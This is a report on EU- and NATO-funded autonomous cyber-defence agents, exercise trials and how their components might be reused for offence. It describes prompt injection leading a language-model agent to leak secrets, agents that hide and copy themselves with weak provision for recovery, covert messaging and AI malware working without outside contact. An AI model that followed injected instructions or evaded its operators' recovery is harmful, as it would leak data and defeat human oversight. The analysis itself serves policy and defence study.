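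AInception answered the same call and ran from December 2022 to November 2025. It received about €8.15 million, according to ASSETS+'s *AI Framework for Improving Cyber Defence Operations* (2020, revised 2023). Its software was to detect hostile behaviour in logs and network traffic, explain the threat, choose a response that took account of the risk to operations, carry it out and check the result. The partners planned to combine these tools into one prototype and test it with military users in realistic scenarios.

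AInception had 18 partners from nine countries, and seven defence ministries sat on its advisory board. The partners included KTH and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, whose researchers later tested defending agents against the automated attacker Lore on the Crate range. AIT does not mention Lore in its account of AInception, so the overlap in institutions does not show that the two efforts shared software, though it is evidence that they shared expertise.

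### Who does what in AIDA

CR14, an Estonian foundation that runs cyber ranges, coordinates AIDA. Some trade press articles, such as Defence Industry Europe's *Thales to lead European AI-driven cyberdefence project for aircraft systems*, name the French company Thales as the project's leader. Thales' own *Protecting aircraft with artificial intelligence* describes the company as technical coordinator and CR14 as responsible for overall coordination. Thales also leads the part of the project that deals with aircraft, which probably explains the confusion.

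The number of partners also differs, with Thales naming 28 and the factsheet 24. The Commission's factsheets leave out affiliated companies and subcontractors, and the four missing names are three more Thales companies and Telespazio, a space company that Leonardo controls.

The partners come from 14 EU countries and Norway. They include large defence companies, specialist security firms such as HarfangLab and Gyala, research bodies such as the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, and an Estonian law firm. With so many partners, individual shares can be small. One research group in Porto has a budget of €753,000, about 2% of the total, according to GECAD's *AIDA*. That figure may be unreliable, because the same page wrongly lists several energy companies as partners.

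### What AIDA is to deliver

The stated product is "a common European framework" of prototype agents that act autonomously or semi-autonomously at every stage of handling an incident. Before an attack, the agent records which hardware and software it is protecting and how they connect. During an attack, it has to sort real alarms from false ones, work out what the intruder is trying to do and respond. It also has to support people at levels from technicians, who may want to know which program made a connection, to political leaders, who may only need to know whether the aircraft can still fly.

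AIT's *Artificial Intelligence Deployable Agent* gives the project's end date as 31 May 2028. By then the Commission wants an agent that can be moved between operating environments and that stores data in several places, so it doesn't depend on one central database. Such an agent would suit a vehicle without a radio link.

**Aircraft.** Thales will develop agents for combat aircraft's electronic-warfare equipment, which detects, jams or deceives enemy radars and radios. Thales writes of developing "a prototype aircraft", but this almost certainly means a prototype for use in an aircraft, because the budget would not pay for a combat aircraft. The agents are to be "frugal", which usually means needing little data and computing power. In combat, a false alarm could lead an agent to shut down a jammer, which might expose the aircraft to a missile.

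Thales plans to test the agents against attacks that combine malware with electromagnetic interference. Its Friendly Hacker Unit, a team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, will also try to deceive or disable the agents. AIDA therefore includes some offensive work, but the targets described publicly are the project's own agents.

Indra is responsible for the platform on which operators deploy, monitor and recover agents. Indra says the wider project environment is meant to let operators "assemble, train, configure, test, deploy and operate" agents. It will base its platform on IndraMind, its existing software for critical operations, and connect it to military command systems. Recovery matters because the AICA design let agents hide and copy themselves but included little about how commanders would get them back.

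Indra calls its platform centralised but also describes agents that work together as a swarm. A central platform could give commanders good control while the network is working. Indra has not explained publicly how it would monitor or recover an agent aboard an aircraft if an enemy were jamming the aircraft's radio link.

Indra will also coordinate a demonstration of agents in "military operations in cyberspace", with a Spanish demonstrator linked to the country's cyberspace combat system. It expects agents to support combat functions that include intelligence, manoeuvre and "fire", which in military language means using weapons or other means against a target. Indra says the agents will provide this support by detecting, analysing and responding to cyberthreats and by helping operators decide. Supporting fire is therefore more likely to mean protecting, for example, the computers that direct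 artillery than helping to attack.

This wording comes from a press release dated 20 May 2025, less than six months into the project (Joint Forces News, *Indra Develops AIDA Core Capability*, 2025). It is better evidence of Indra's ambitions than of a working system.

### Attack and response in AIDA's call

The Commission requires the AIDA agent to carry out "automated and semi-automated incident management on different cyber defence systems" and to build up knowledge of its "own protected ICT systems". The optional tasks that concern the enemy are analytical, such as examining malware, following the stages of an intrusion and "assessing potential attacker intentions". The Commission did not ask the developers for penetration testing, attack tools or action outside friendly networks.

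The most forceful language is in the introduction, which refers to possible future "defences that automatically interdict attackers and reshape networks to mitigate offensive operations". An agent can interdict an attacker by closing a connection on its own side, so this does not imply breaking into the attacker's server. However, the text does not state where an agent may act. It has no equivalent of the own-host limit, even though Thales presents AIDA as the first European project of its kind in support of NATO's AICA concept.

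The Commission relied more on human control. Once deployed, the agent must work by itself, but it must also permit "manual interruption" and be able to explain its decisions. An operator could interrupt an agent to stop it from acting outside a friendly network, but only if the connection worked and the operator noticed in time.

In the call, the Commission also cites *self-play*, in which a program improves by playing against itself, as an example of a promising training method, but does not require it. In network defence, one side has to play the attacker. That attacker might exist only inside a simulator, like the ones that KTH and the CAGE competitions used.

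AIDA's developers do need real attacks for the compulsory final test, in which they must enter the agent in a live-fire exercise and compare it with human defending teams. In such an exercise, attackers try to break into a working network set up for the purpose. People could carry out all of these attacks. Humans clearly beat the trained agents in the Crate trial, so the comparison should show whether AIDA has closed that gap on a network its developers did not design, provided that the organisers choose one the agent has not trained on.

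CR14 is well placed to arrange such tests because it also coordinates CITADEL Range, a project to build a next-generation cyber range. The range will cost almost twice as much as the agents. The European Commission's *EDF 2024 Adopted Award Decision* (2025) puts its cost at €60.4 million, with up to €48 million from the EU.

### The call for an automated penetration tester

In the same year as AIDA's call, the European Commission did ask for software that attacks. Its *Call for spin-in EDF research actions implemented via actual cost grants* (2023) includes a topic on automating penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a network to find its weaknesses. Welcomeurope's *Spin-in EDF research actions implemented via cost grants* gives the topic's budget as €14 million. The grants were for adapting the results of civilian EU research to military use.

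The Commission wanted an AI "capable of making relevant decisions" during a test. It would scan a network, choose a way to exploit a weakness and judge whether the attempt had worked. If the attempt failed, it would decide whether it had chosen the wrong method or another security measure had blocked it. It would also compare possible actions by their long-term value. Such software would be an attacking agent, and its planning would resemble the AICA defender's, but with a different goal.

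The topic explicitly excludes "non-cooperative computer networks". The network's owner has to run the test. Operators must also be able to set how aggressive the software is and list the machines it may or may not touch.

Some of the requirements would make the software less useful to a real intruder. The network's owner may give it information about the network in advance or set the antivirus program to allow its files. It must leave realistic traces in the logs so that defenders can practise finding them, while most intruders want to leave as few as possible. Other requirements, such as scanning a network without being blocked, are closer to what an intruder needs. The boundary between authorised testing and intrusion depends on the owner's consent, which software cannot easily check.

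Grants under this topic could pay for research, studies and a design, but not for a system prototype or its testing, so even a successful project would end at an earlier stage than AIDA. The call is good evidence that the Commission wanted to fund this capability for use on friendly networks, but not of how capable the resulting software became.

### The selection of April 2026

The Commission chose 57 of 410 proposals in its 2025 calls, for a total of €1.07 billion (The Brussels Times, *EU defence fund channels €1 billion into drones, cyber and Eastern Flank*, 2026). The average project has 18 participants from nine countries (European Commission, *EDF 2025 call results*), so AIDA's consortium is large even by the fund's standards. The two cyber topics shared a budget of €54 million (European Commission, *EDF calls for proposals 2025*).

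STRATUS is the closest of the new projects to AIDA. The 36-month, €19.9 million project aims to protect swarms of uncrewed vehicles from cyberattack and electromagnetic interference. The technology company Nortal leads 13 partners, including Safran and the Estonian robot maker Milrem Robotics. They want the vehicles to detect an attack, adapt in real time and continue their mission. Disruption to one component of a swarm can affect the whole formation, a problem that a single aircraft does not have.

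STRATUS also has a Ukrainian subcontractor, whose battlefield experience is meant to guide the work. The 2025 calls were the first to allow Ukrainian organisations as subcontractors, according to Defense News' *EU pumps over 1 billion into defense R&D centered around Ukraine war* (2026).

STRATUS appears to respond to a call topic on the resilience of autonomous vehicles. The expected results in FASI's *EDF-2025-LS-RA-SI-CYBER-3RAV-STEP* (2025) include automated penetration testing and the ability to "emulate threat agents during training, exercises, and system tests". This passage may not mean that STRATUS will build an attacking agent, because the 2023 call for a penetration tester contains almost the same wording and the Commission may have reused it. Nortal does not mention an attacking agent in its description of the project.

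ECC2, another of the selected projects, is a command system rather than an agent. The Norwegian company Kongsberg, one of its partners, says it will let the EU and its member states "coordinate and execute operations in cyberspace", without specifying that these are defensive. ECC2 probably falls under the other 2025 cyber topic. FASI's *EDF-2025-DA-CYBER-CDOC-STEP* (2025) calls this topic "Improved cyber defence operations capabilities", but the topic's expected results refer more broadly to "conducting cyberspace operations". If STRATUS took €19.9 million of the cyber budget, about €34 million remained for this topic.

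Two older projects have similarly broad aims. The €37.5 million ECYSAP EYE project, which Indra coordinates, is building a platform that shows commanders what is happening in cyberspace. The European Commission's *ECYSAP EYE* (2024) announces a "shift from a purely defensive posture" towards treating changes in cyberspace as opportunities. The platform is meant to suggest options and provide for their "enforcements", which the factsheet does not define. The European Commission's *EUCINF* (2023) describes the second project's toolbox for "Cyber and Information Warfare".

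None of these three descriptions mentions an autonomous attacker, but they show that the fund's cyber work goes beyond protecting its users' own machines. A command system could send orders to a defending agent, a human team or an offensive unit, and the public descriptions of ECC2 do not rule out any of these.

### Autonomy, permitted actions and stage

| Project or topic | Autonomy sought | Actions described in public | Stage |
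|---|---|---|---|
| EU-GUARDIAN | Automates larger parts of the work; its call allowed responses "if permitted" | Handling incidents on defended networks | Proofs of concept, first due in late 2025 |
| AInception | Automated choice and execution of responses | Detecting, explaining and responding to intrusions | Proof of concept; ended November 2025 |
| AIDA | Autonomous and semi-autonomous, with manual interruption | The whole incident cycle, including aircraft systems | Prototypes due by May 2028 |
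| Penetration-testing topic | AI chooses steps within an operator's limits | Scanning and exploiting a network with its owner's consent | Research and design |
| STRATUS | Adapts in real time; human role not stated | Detecting attacks and keeping a swarm working | Selected April 2026 |
| ECC2 | Not stated | Coordinating and executing cyber operations | Selected April 2026 |

Between 2021 and 2023 the Commission moved from allowing projects to explore automated decisions to requiring such decisions, and from proofs of concept to prototypes that must face human opponents. There is less evidence that it changed where the agents may act. EU-GUARDIAN, AInception and AIDA all concern incidents on networks that their users already defend, and the penetration tester needs the owner's consent.

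The table compares the projects' aims. A project that aims for a high degree of autonomy may still produce an agent that mostly gives advice, because consortium members have a commercial interest in sounding ambitious and armed forces have good reason to be cautious with software that can switch off equipment in combat.

### What "sovereign" means in these projects

Thales calls AIDA's agent "sovereign", and Kongsberg uses the same word for ECC2. Here it means that European companies and governments control the technology, so no outside country can stop them from using or changing it. In AIDA's call, the Commission writes of a "technologically independent" European defence industry. Unlike NATO's *sovereign cyber effects*, which are offensive, a sovereign agent can be purely defensive.

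European control still allows some non-European involvement. AIDA includes the Czech subsidiary of Honeywell, an American company. Firms under the control of a non-associated country can generally join EDF projects only if their host government approves guarantees, so Honeywell presumably provided them. The call also suggests using threat categories from MITRE, another American organisation. Neither Honeywell's participation nor the use of MITRE's categories would necessarily give the United States control over the finished agent.

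AIDA's public descriptions list no suppliers of models, chips or cloud services, so it is harder to establish how far the project depends on foreign ones.

AIDA may depend little on foreign AI models if it uses small agents trained by reinforcement learning, which its partners could train from scratch. The 2023 call mentions deep learning and reinforcement learning but not language models. If the partners use a language model to explain incidents to commanders, they will have to choose between a European model and a foreign one that they can run on their own computers.

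Cloud services should matter less in combat, since AIDA's agents have to work where they are deployed. The partners could still train them on a foreign cloud service. Foreign hardware is the most difficult dependence to avoid. American companies design most of the advanced AI chips, and even the small agents in the Swedish trial ran on an Intel processor. The call asks for "state-of-the-art hardware" without requiring a European design. The word "sovereign" fairly describes who is meant to control AIDA's software, but there is no public evidence that the whole system will be free of foreign parts.

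### Results and restricted deliverables

The 42-month AIDA project reached its halfway point in September 2026. Its partners have published aims, budgets and a division of work, but apparently no test results for an agent. There is also little public evidence of how well the EU-GUARDIAN and AInception prototypes performed. Researchers in the CAGE competitions and the Crate trial, by contrast, published scores and data that others could examine.

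Defence projects have good reasons to restrict their deliverables. A report on the attacks that an aircraft's agent fails to detect would be valuable to an enemy. But the restrictions also hide the details that would settle how defensive an agent is:

- the actions it can take without approval, and whether any of them affect machines outside the defended network;
- the attackers that its developers use for training and testing, and whether these work on real systems;
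- the capability requirements that governments agreed, which may go beyond the published call;
- who receives the source code, and what they may do with it.

Companies and governments with access to the restricted material can answer some of these questions. Outsiders have only call texts and press releases, which would probably look the same whether or not a member state later adapted the software for its own offensive operations. AIDA's live-fire test is the most likely source of firmer public evidence, because exercises involve many participants and organisers often publicise them. The organisers could release a score comparing the agent with human teams without disclosing the weaknesses they found.

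## Trials in NATO exercises, from Cyber Coalition to Crossed Swords

AIDA's developers have yet to enter their agent in a live-fire exercise, but NATO exercises have included early agents since 2022. Unlike simulators, exercises can show how people work with an agent under pressure. But they are poor experiments, because organisers run them mainly to train people and hold each one only once a year, whereas CAGE 4 scores a defender over 100 episodes.

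### A prototype agent at Cyber Coalition 2022

Cyber Coalition is NATO's main annual cyber defence exercise. Before the 2022 edition, NATO Allied Command Transformation announced three experiments. One would assess whether an AI tool could help detect threats and protect networks faster and more automatically. The other two dealt with sharing machine-readable defensive information and with dashboards of public information, including social media posts.

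The AI tool was a prototype of the AICA design from Argonne National Laboratory. Blakely, Billings and colleagues gave it to three randomly chosen teams out of six, as they describe in *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (2023).

Each team had to set up the computers and power supply of a fictional military base and keep them running. The electricity came from a simulated micro-grid, a small local power network. According to SoS-VO's *International Experts Put Argonne's Cybersecurity Defense Software Through the Wringer*, critical systems could go offline if an intruder interfered with them or the power stayed off for more than ten minutes. The teams worked remotely from different countries and knew nothing about the scenario or the networks beforehand. They also attacked each other throughout, so the agent faced human opponents who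 could change their methods, unlike the scripted attackers in CAGE.

Blakely and colleagues measured total system uptime and asked the teams for their own assessments. All six teams kept their grids online, Argonne National Laboratory reported. This left the agent little room to show an advantage on the most important part of the mission. In their abstract, Blakely and colleagues do not claim that teams with the agent had more uptime. They write that the trial showed where the prototype needed work, especially in its automated responses and its interactions with operators. Blakely, who led the experiment with specialists from Allied Command Transformation, also valued being able to see the network as the agent represented it, including relationships between attack patterns.

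Random assignment strengthens this design because it prevents the researchers from giving the agent to the best teams. But six teams are very few. There are 20 ways to pick three teams out of six, so even if the agent made no difference, the three teams that had it would take the top three places in one trial out of 20. The best possible ranking for the agent would therefore only just reach the 5% significance level that researchers commonly require.

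A useful agent could easily miss that mark. Suppose the agent gives a team a four-in-five chance of finishing ahead of any one team without it. In a simple model, the remaining teams compete for each place from the top down, and a team with the agent is four times as likely to take the place as a team without it. The chance that the three teams with the agent take the top three places is then

12/15 × 8/11 × 4/7 ≈ 0.33

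Two trials in three would fail to produce a clean sweep, even though the agent was a great help.

The teams also attacked each other, which further complicates the comparison. If the agent saved its operators time, they could spend it attacking, which would cause more downtime for the teams without an agent and make the agent look like a better defender than it was. The teams also knew whether they had the agent, which may have influenced their reports, and Argonne was helping to evaluate its own product.

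Three teams are enough, though, to find practical faults that developers can fix, such as a crew misreading an alert or being unable to tell why the agent acted. The trial is best understood as a test for such faults. Argonne later received money from the US Department of Homeland Security to develop the software further, which shows official interest but is weak evidence of how well the agent defended a network.

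### Language models as defensive planners

A language model too slow to stop malware may still be fast enough to help plan a defence, because planning leaves staff time to check its work. Sarjakivi and Moilanen tested this idea in *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, at the University of Jyväskylä with support from the Finnish defence ministry. They used material from Locked Shields 2025, a CCDCOE exercise in which teams defend a fictional country's military systems and critical infrastructure from live attacks. More than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part. All 17 defending teams received the same scenario, rules of engagement and operations order, which makes their choices easier to compare.

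Each AI agent had to turn this material into an operations plan. Sarjakivi and Moilanen concentrated on two decisions: which systems to protect first, and how many people to assign to each job. They built five versions of the agent:

1. The first received a simple request.
2. The second received detailed instructions that followed published advice on writing prompts.
3. The third could also search a store of documents for relevant passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.
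4. The fourth also had background information that the researchers had selected and put directly into its instructions.
5. The fifth also used a "Wargamer", a separate tool that looks for weaknesses in a plan and recommends changes.

The researchers ran every version with three models. OpenAI's GPT-5 runs only on central servers, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are open models that an armed force can run offline on its own hardware. Each of the 15 combinations produced three plans, and the researchers kept the most comprehensive and coherent one.

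Three experts who had led their own nations' Locked Shields teams then scored each plan from 1 to 10. They also judged whether the plan could be carried out and whether its priorities and staffing were reasonable. A "yes" counted as 1, "partially" as 0.5 and "no" as 0.

Version 4 did best, scoring 7 out of 10 overall and 80% for executability. When it ran on GPT-5, all three experts fully approved its priorities. The other versions invented some of the systems they had to defend, left some out, or both. Version 5 had the most help but did worse than version 4. The researchers gave it version 4's plan to improve, but it concentrated on technical details, some of them invented, and lost the complete list of systems. Sarjakivi and Moilanen suspect that the model had too much text to process and drifted from its original task.

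The agents were much weaker on staffing, where their plans looked very different from what the human teams had done:

| | AI plans | Human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | On average 85% below the human average | Best teams 23% below the human average |
| Organisation with few levels | Over 93% | Under 19% |
| Squads based on the systems they defend, or a matrix structure | 33% | The most common arrangement |

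For example, if the average human team had 200 members, the best human teams would have had about 154 and the agents would have proposed about 30. A smaller team is not necessarily a mistake, but the agents' teams were much too small. Sarjakivi and Moilanen think old training data may be partly responsible, since teams in the exercise have grown more than tenfold in ten years. The small teams probably also explain the flat organisation, because 30 people need fewer layers of command than 200.

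The study offers only a limited comparison between AI and people. The human teams' plans were not available, so the researchers inferred the teams' main decisions from reports that most teams wrote after the exercise. The experts scored only the AI plans, so it is hard to know whether 7 out of 10 is close to what a good staff officer would get. The scores are also unstable because there were few experts. If one expert changed a "yes" to "partially", a plan's score would change by 17 percentage points. Keeping the best of three attempts also raised the scores, although a commander could do the same.

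Sarjakivi and Moilanen conclude that AI agents can significantly speed up planning. This is likely, since a model can draft a plan in minutes, but they report no planning times, and someone still has to check that the systems it mentions exist. They consider agents not yet ready to run defensive operations alone, because the plans varied too much from one attempt to the next. All three models date from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better.

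Sarjakivi and Moilanen tested only the planning, but they also propose a larger system in which the planner is one of six agents. Two others would supply threat intelligence and a picture of the current situation. The remaining three would turn the plan into tasks, deal with setbacks, and review the operation afterwards. An experienced person would decide how much freedom each agent has, based on how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone could correct it.

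One of their warnings applies to any agent built on a language model. If an agent can access secret data, read material from untrusted sources and send messages to the outside, an enemy could hide instructions in that material and make the agent leak the secrets. Designers can prevent this by removing any one of these three abilities. The proposed system could fit on a single isolated computer, which would stop it from sending messages outside, but it could not use GPT-5 there.

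### Crossed Swords 2025

The competing teams in Locked Shields only defend. Crossed Swords grew out of training for the CCDCOE's red team, the specialists who play the attackers in Locked Shields. It now trains headquarters staff as well as technical specialists.

About 240 people from around 40 nations took part in Crossed Swords in November 2025. According to Estonian World's *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn* (2025), they practised defensive and "full-spectrum offensive" cyber operations in a simulated conflict. Tõnis Saar, the CCDCOE's director, called for "a wartime mentality, including strong offensive cyber capabilities".

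The Estonian Cyber Command led one of the exercise's two cyber headquarters, and NATO's Cyberspace Operations Centre and Cyber Security Centre led the other. Each headquarters represented a fictional nation, so the NATO staff's part in an exercise with offensive units does not mean that the alliance has begun to run offensive operations itself.

Dall and Hladky, the exercise's director and deputy director, say in their slides *Exercise Crossed Swords* that some of the offensive cyber units were under a headquarters' command and others acted as volunteers. The participants also included forensic specialists, legal advisers, special operations forces and threat hunters, who look for intruders that automatic detection has missed.

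The organisers used the exercise for what they called "initial experimentation" with AI. They set up a server of their own with limited computing power and installed freely available language models on it. The planners first did their work without AI and then with it. They could ask the system questions about a collection of documents that included:

- the scenario, descriptions of the fictional countries and the starting conditions;
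- the first four phases of NATO's directive on planning operations;
- AJP-3.20, NATO's cyberspace doctrine;
- standard templates for analysing a country's politics, economy, infrastructure and population.

The server used retrieval-augmented generation, as did the third version of the Jyväskylä agent. This lets a small model answer from documents it was not trained on, though it can still misread them.

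Dall and Hladky report that the planners could get results in seconds that would otherwise have taken several hours to compile. They add that planners need to know the subject and the documents well to ask useful questions and to notice errors and gaps in the answers. They present the AI as decision support with a "human in the loop".

The claim about speed is plausible for compiling information, but the order of the experiment makes it difficult to measure any wider benefit. The planners had already worked on the problem once before they used the AI, so they would probably have been faster the second time even without it. The organisers could have separated the effect of practice from that of the AI by having half of the planners start with the AI. The slides also contain no planning times, error counts or scores for the finished plans.

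This system only gave advice, and the set-up described gave the model no way to act on a network. The participants were planning both offensive and defensive operations with AJP-3.20 available to consult, so the advice could serve one as easily as the other.

Dall and Hladky expect AI to do more than this. They list offensive, defensive and "exploitation" operations among its possible uses, and think "national" AI agents may one day compete to defend their countries' interests. The 2025 experiment did not test these expectations of the organisers.

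By April 2026 the CCDCOE seemed more impressed. *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that after the exercise a CCDCOE representative described language models as "a massive force multiplier" for both defence and offence, and said that nothing like this had existed in its current form a year earlier. That year covers most of the time since the Jyväskylä researchers' exercise, but the comment is an organiser's impression, not a measured result.

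### Crossed Swords 2026

The next Crossed Swords ran from 2 to 6 November 2026. It had more than 250 participants from over 40 countries, according to *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026). This time the participants used a commercial product called Daybreak to build AI agents.

*OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* (Turner, 2026) describes the May 2026 launch of Daybreak, which OpenAI presented as a way to help developers make software secure from the start. Daybreak extends an earlier programme that gave selected organisations access to some of OpenAI's models to find and repair vulnerabilities.

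OpenAI is also the main source for what happened at the exercise. According to its statement, as summarised in *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (EconoTimes, 2026), participants in a new training component built, deployed and evaluated agents for cyber operations and worked alongside them, with an emphasis on human oversight. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) and *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (Fox and Lion, 2026) give much the same account, but they appear to draw on the same statement, so they do little to confirm it.

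OpenAI's phrase "cyber operations" covers both attack and defence. The company describes Daybreak in purely defensive terms, as a tool for vetted defenders who review software, investigate suspicious activity and test repairs. But on the second day of the exercise, Kovacs (2026) reported in the press article *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* that the CCDCOE was bringing agents and Daybreak into *offensive* cyber operations training.

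These accounts do not necessarily conflict. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to authorised work, and an attack on a cyber range is authorised if the range's owner has agreed to it. Checking whether a vulnerability is real also often means trying to exploit it. Given the purpose of Crossed Swords, the agents probably supported both kinds of operation. There is decent evidence that participants used them in offensive training, but much less about what the agents did there. Kovacs' description could fit an agent that summarises scan results or one that breaks into a server.

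The public accounts mention only human oversight and participants working alongside the agents. A person may have approved every command, approved only the risky ones, or watched the agent work and been able to stop it. An agent that takes 100 steps in an hour would need a decision every 36 seconds under the first arrangement, and perhaps none under the third. Neither OpenAI's account nor the press coverage specifies which arrangement the organisers used, or whether the rules were stricter for offensive steps than for defensive ones.

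According to OpenAI, participants evaluated their agents, but neither the scores nor the criteria have been published. The criteria may have included whether an agent completed its task, how much time it saved, or how often a person had to correct it. The exercise therefore shows that multinational teams could build agents and use them within a week, but not how good the agents were.

Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, writes that "NATO operators" built and deployed the agents, but some participants must have come from outside the alliance, since over 40 countries took part and NATO has only 32 members. The CCDCOE, which ran the exercise, is also not part of NATO's command structure. Participants may take their new skills home to national cyber units, but the exercise is not evidence that NATO has adopted these agents for its own operations.

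Crossed Swords went from small open models that answered questions on a local server in 2025 to agents that participants deployed in 2026, using OpenAI's technology. The newer models are much more capable, but OpenAI decides who may use them and for what. They also presumably run in OpenAI's data centres, so the 2026 exercise did not test AICA's case of a vehicle without a radio link.

### OpenAI's models on NATO's own networks

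In a much larger arrangement, separate from the training in Tallinn, the NATO Communications and Information Agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models through Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, this access helps protect allied networks, and NATO has used "up to 300 billion raw input and output tokens per month".

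A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. At 300 billion tokens a month, the models would process an average of over 100,000 a second. The figure comes from the company that sells the service, and "up to" means that it describes the busiest month. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI did not specify the period the figure covers.

The figure is also a poor guide to how much work the models do, because an agent may reread its whole record before each step. Suppose that every step adds 2,000 tokens to this record. Over a task of 100 steps, the agent reads

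2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens

On this assumption, 300 billion tokens would cover about 30,000 such tasks a month, or 1,000 a day, including tasks where the model found nothing or made a mistake. That is still heavy use, but far less than one might assume from the headline figure.

The agency seems to be at an early stage. Its general manager, Dylan Browne, said that wider use would help it understand the economics of the models, "evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions". OpenAI is one of several suppliers. NATO is also expanding its cooperation with Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and ESET, according to InternetUA's *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026). A NATO official told DiMolfetta and Konkel that the alliance's spending on cyber defence had risen tenfold.

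The best public evidence of results comes from European agencies that used similar tools. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, checked 27 software projects with several AI models. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws found and confirmed about 84 of them (95%). That false alarm rate is impressively low compared with the trouble the trained agents had on the Crate range. But the 95% figure covers models from several companies, and OpenAI gave no separate figure for its own.

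The result also does not show how many flaws the models missed. According to Fox and Lion, citing another outlet, the review covered source code and not running applications. Finding a flaw in source code differs from responding to an intruder because reviewers can work slowly, and a false alarm wastes a maintainer's time. A defending agent that acts on a false alarm may shut down a working server.

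CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had seen. This is stronger evidence than a token count because other people could check the outcome, but the models assisted skilled researchers rather than acting as autonomous defenders.

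The agency's use of OpenAI's models is not evidence that NATO uses them for offence. OpenAI lists only defensive tasks, and a different organisation runs the offensive training at Crossed Swords, though both organisations use Daybreak.

### Cyber Coalition 2026

Cyber Coalition returned to Estonia a few weeks after Crossed Swords. *НАТО провела крупнейшие в своей истории киберучения* (Nikolaev, 2026), an article from a Russian state outlet, says it ran from 27 November to 4 December 2026. Citing the Financial Times, InternetUA reports more than 1,800 military and civilian participants, the most in the exercise's history. Nikolaev gives about 1,300 from 29 member states. NATO Allied Command Transformation published the same figures for the 2025 edition, so Nikolaev probably repeated those.

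In 2026 participants practised responding to attacks on digital systems in their own countries, rather than defending invented countries as in earlier years. The imaginary enemy launched coordinated attacks on countries in eastern Europe and the Balkans, aiming to disable energy infrastructure and disrupt aviation and railways. Its methods and aims resembled those of Russia's intelligence services, though the organisers did not name Russia. Ukrainian specialists took part so that others could learn from their experience.

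Neither InternetUA nor Nikolaev mentions AI agents in the exercise. Some participants probably used AI, since NATO's institutions already had access to Daybreak. Allied Command Transformation describes the 2025 exercise as a cornerstone of its cyber experiments, and its call for the 2026 experiments covered AI agents. An agent may therefore have been used, but there is no public evidence of this.

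Cyber Coalition, with 1,800 participants, would be a good place to repeat the 2022 trial on a larger scale. With six teams, the 2022 result could reach the 5% significance level only if every team with the agent outperformed every team without it. A repeat could use 12 teams and again give the agent to a random half. Comparing each team with the agent to each team without it would give 36 pairs, and the result would still reach the 5% level if the teams with the agent did worse in as many as seven of them.

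## Which parts of a defending agent would serve an attacker

A member state that wanted to reuse defensive work in an offensive operation could take only the parts of a defending agent that suit it. A part is more useful for offence if it works on a network that its user does not own, if the new user can avoid rebuilding it, and if it supplies something that attackers lack. If attackers already have something as good, the part adds little, however easy it is to reuse.

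In this section, "attacker" means a national cyber unit, since member states hold the offensive tools. A criminal group has less money and fewer specialists, so it might gain more from some parts of a defending agent.

### Sensing, planning and learned policies

The AICA agent senses its surroundings by reading the host's files and logs with administrator rights and comparing them with a record of how the system normally behaves. An intruder starts without those rights or that record. It could run similar software after gaining administrator rights, but by then it would have done the hardest part, and attackers already have plenty of tools for examining a machine they control.

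Planning is easier to reuse, because a search through sequences of actions works for any goal. But the AICA planner also needs rules that predict what each action will do, and those rules describe a friendly vehicle. For offence, someone would have to replace the goals, the list of actions and nearly all the rules, which would leave little more than a search procedure found in any AI textbook.

Trained policies are the least reusable part, and an offensive unit would save time by training new ones from scratch. A CAGE 2 defender's neural network has learned only when to take defensive actions, such as scanning or restoring a host. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a research agenda from West Point, notes that most such agents also have fixed lists of inputs and actions, so they must be retrained for a computer network of a different size and restructured to take a new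 kind of action. The Swedish agents and KEEP, which represent the computer network as a graph, adapt better to changes in its size, but they still choose among defensive actions.

An enemy who stole a copy of the policy could still test attacks on it in private and learn which ones it misses. KTH's experiment gives some reason to worry about this, since every defender did worse against an attacker that behaved in unfamiliar ways. This is a good reason to keep trained policies secret, but it is a different problem from a government using its own defensive work for offence.

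### Stealth, movement and coordination

AICA's methods for hiding messages in ordinary traffic would also work on an enemy network. Attackers had these methods first, and the NATO researchers drew on them, listing botnets among their related work. Their main idea for protecting the agent, separating it from the operating system at the hardware level, requires the device owner's cooperation.

The agent also depends on the network's owner to move between machines. In the AICA scenario, Blue-17 copies itself to a neighbouring device through a program already installed there, which checks its credentials. An enemy's computer has no such program, so the agent would have to break into each new machine, and the design contains no method for that.

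Of the AICA functions, coordination without outside contact seems the most likely to give attackers something new. Malware usually takes instructions over an outside connection, which defenders can look for and cut. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting autonomous attacks, expect that AI-powered malware could work inside a victim's network with little or no outside contact, analyse data there and send back only what matters. A NATO agent on a vehicle with a jammed radio has to solve much the same problem of continuing its task without outside instructions.

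The research has not yet produced a tested method for keeping a group of agents on mission for days without contact. AICA Release 2.0 only outlines how agents might cooperate, and the CAGE 4 defenders exchange short messages in one particular game. Neither would help an attacker much. A tested method would help more, because it would depend much less on whether the mission was defensive.

### Training environments, attacking agents and people

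Simulators and cyber ranges would help an attacker prepare, but only if skills learned there work on a real target. They would need very little rebuilding for this purpose. By 2023, all the major training environments could train attackers, and the owner of a range only has to change which agents train on it. Large cyber powers have their own ranges, but a smaller country might gain a lot from access to a shared one, such as the EU-funded CITADEL Range.

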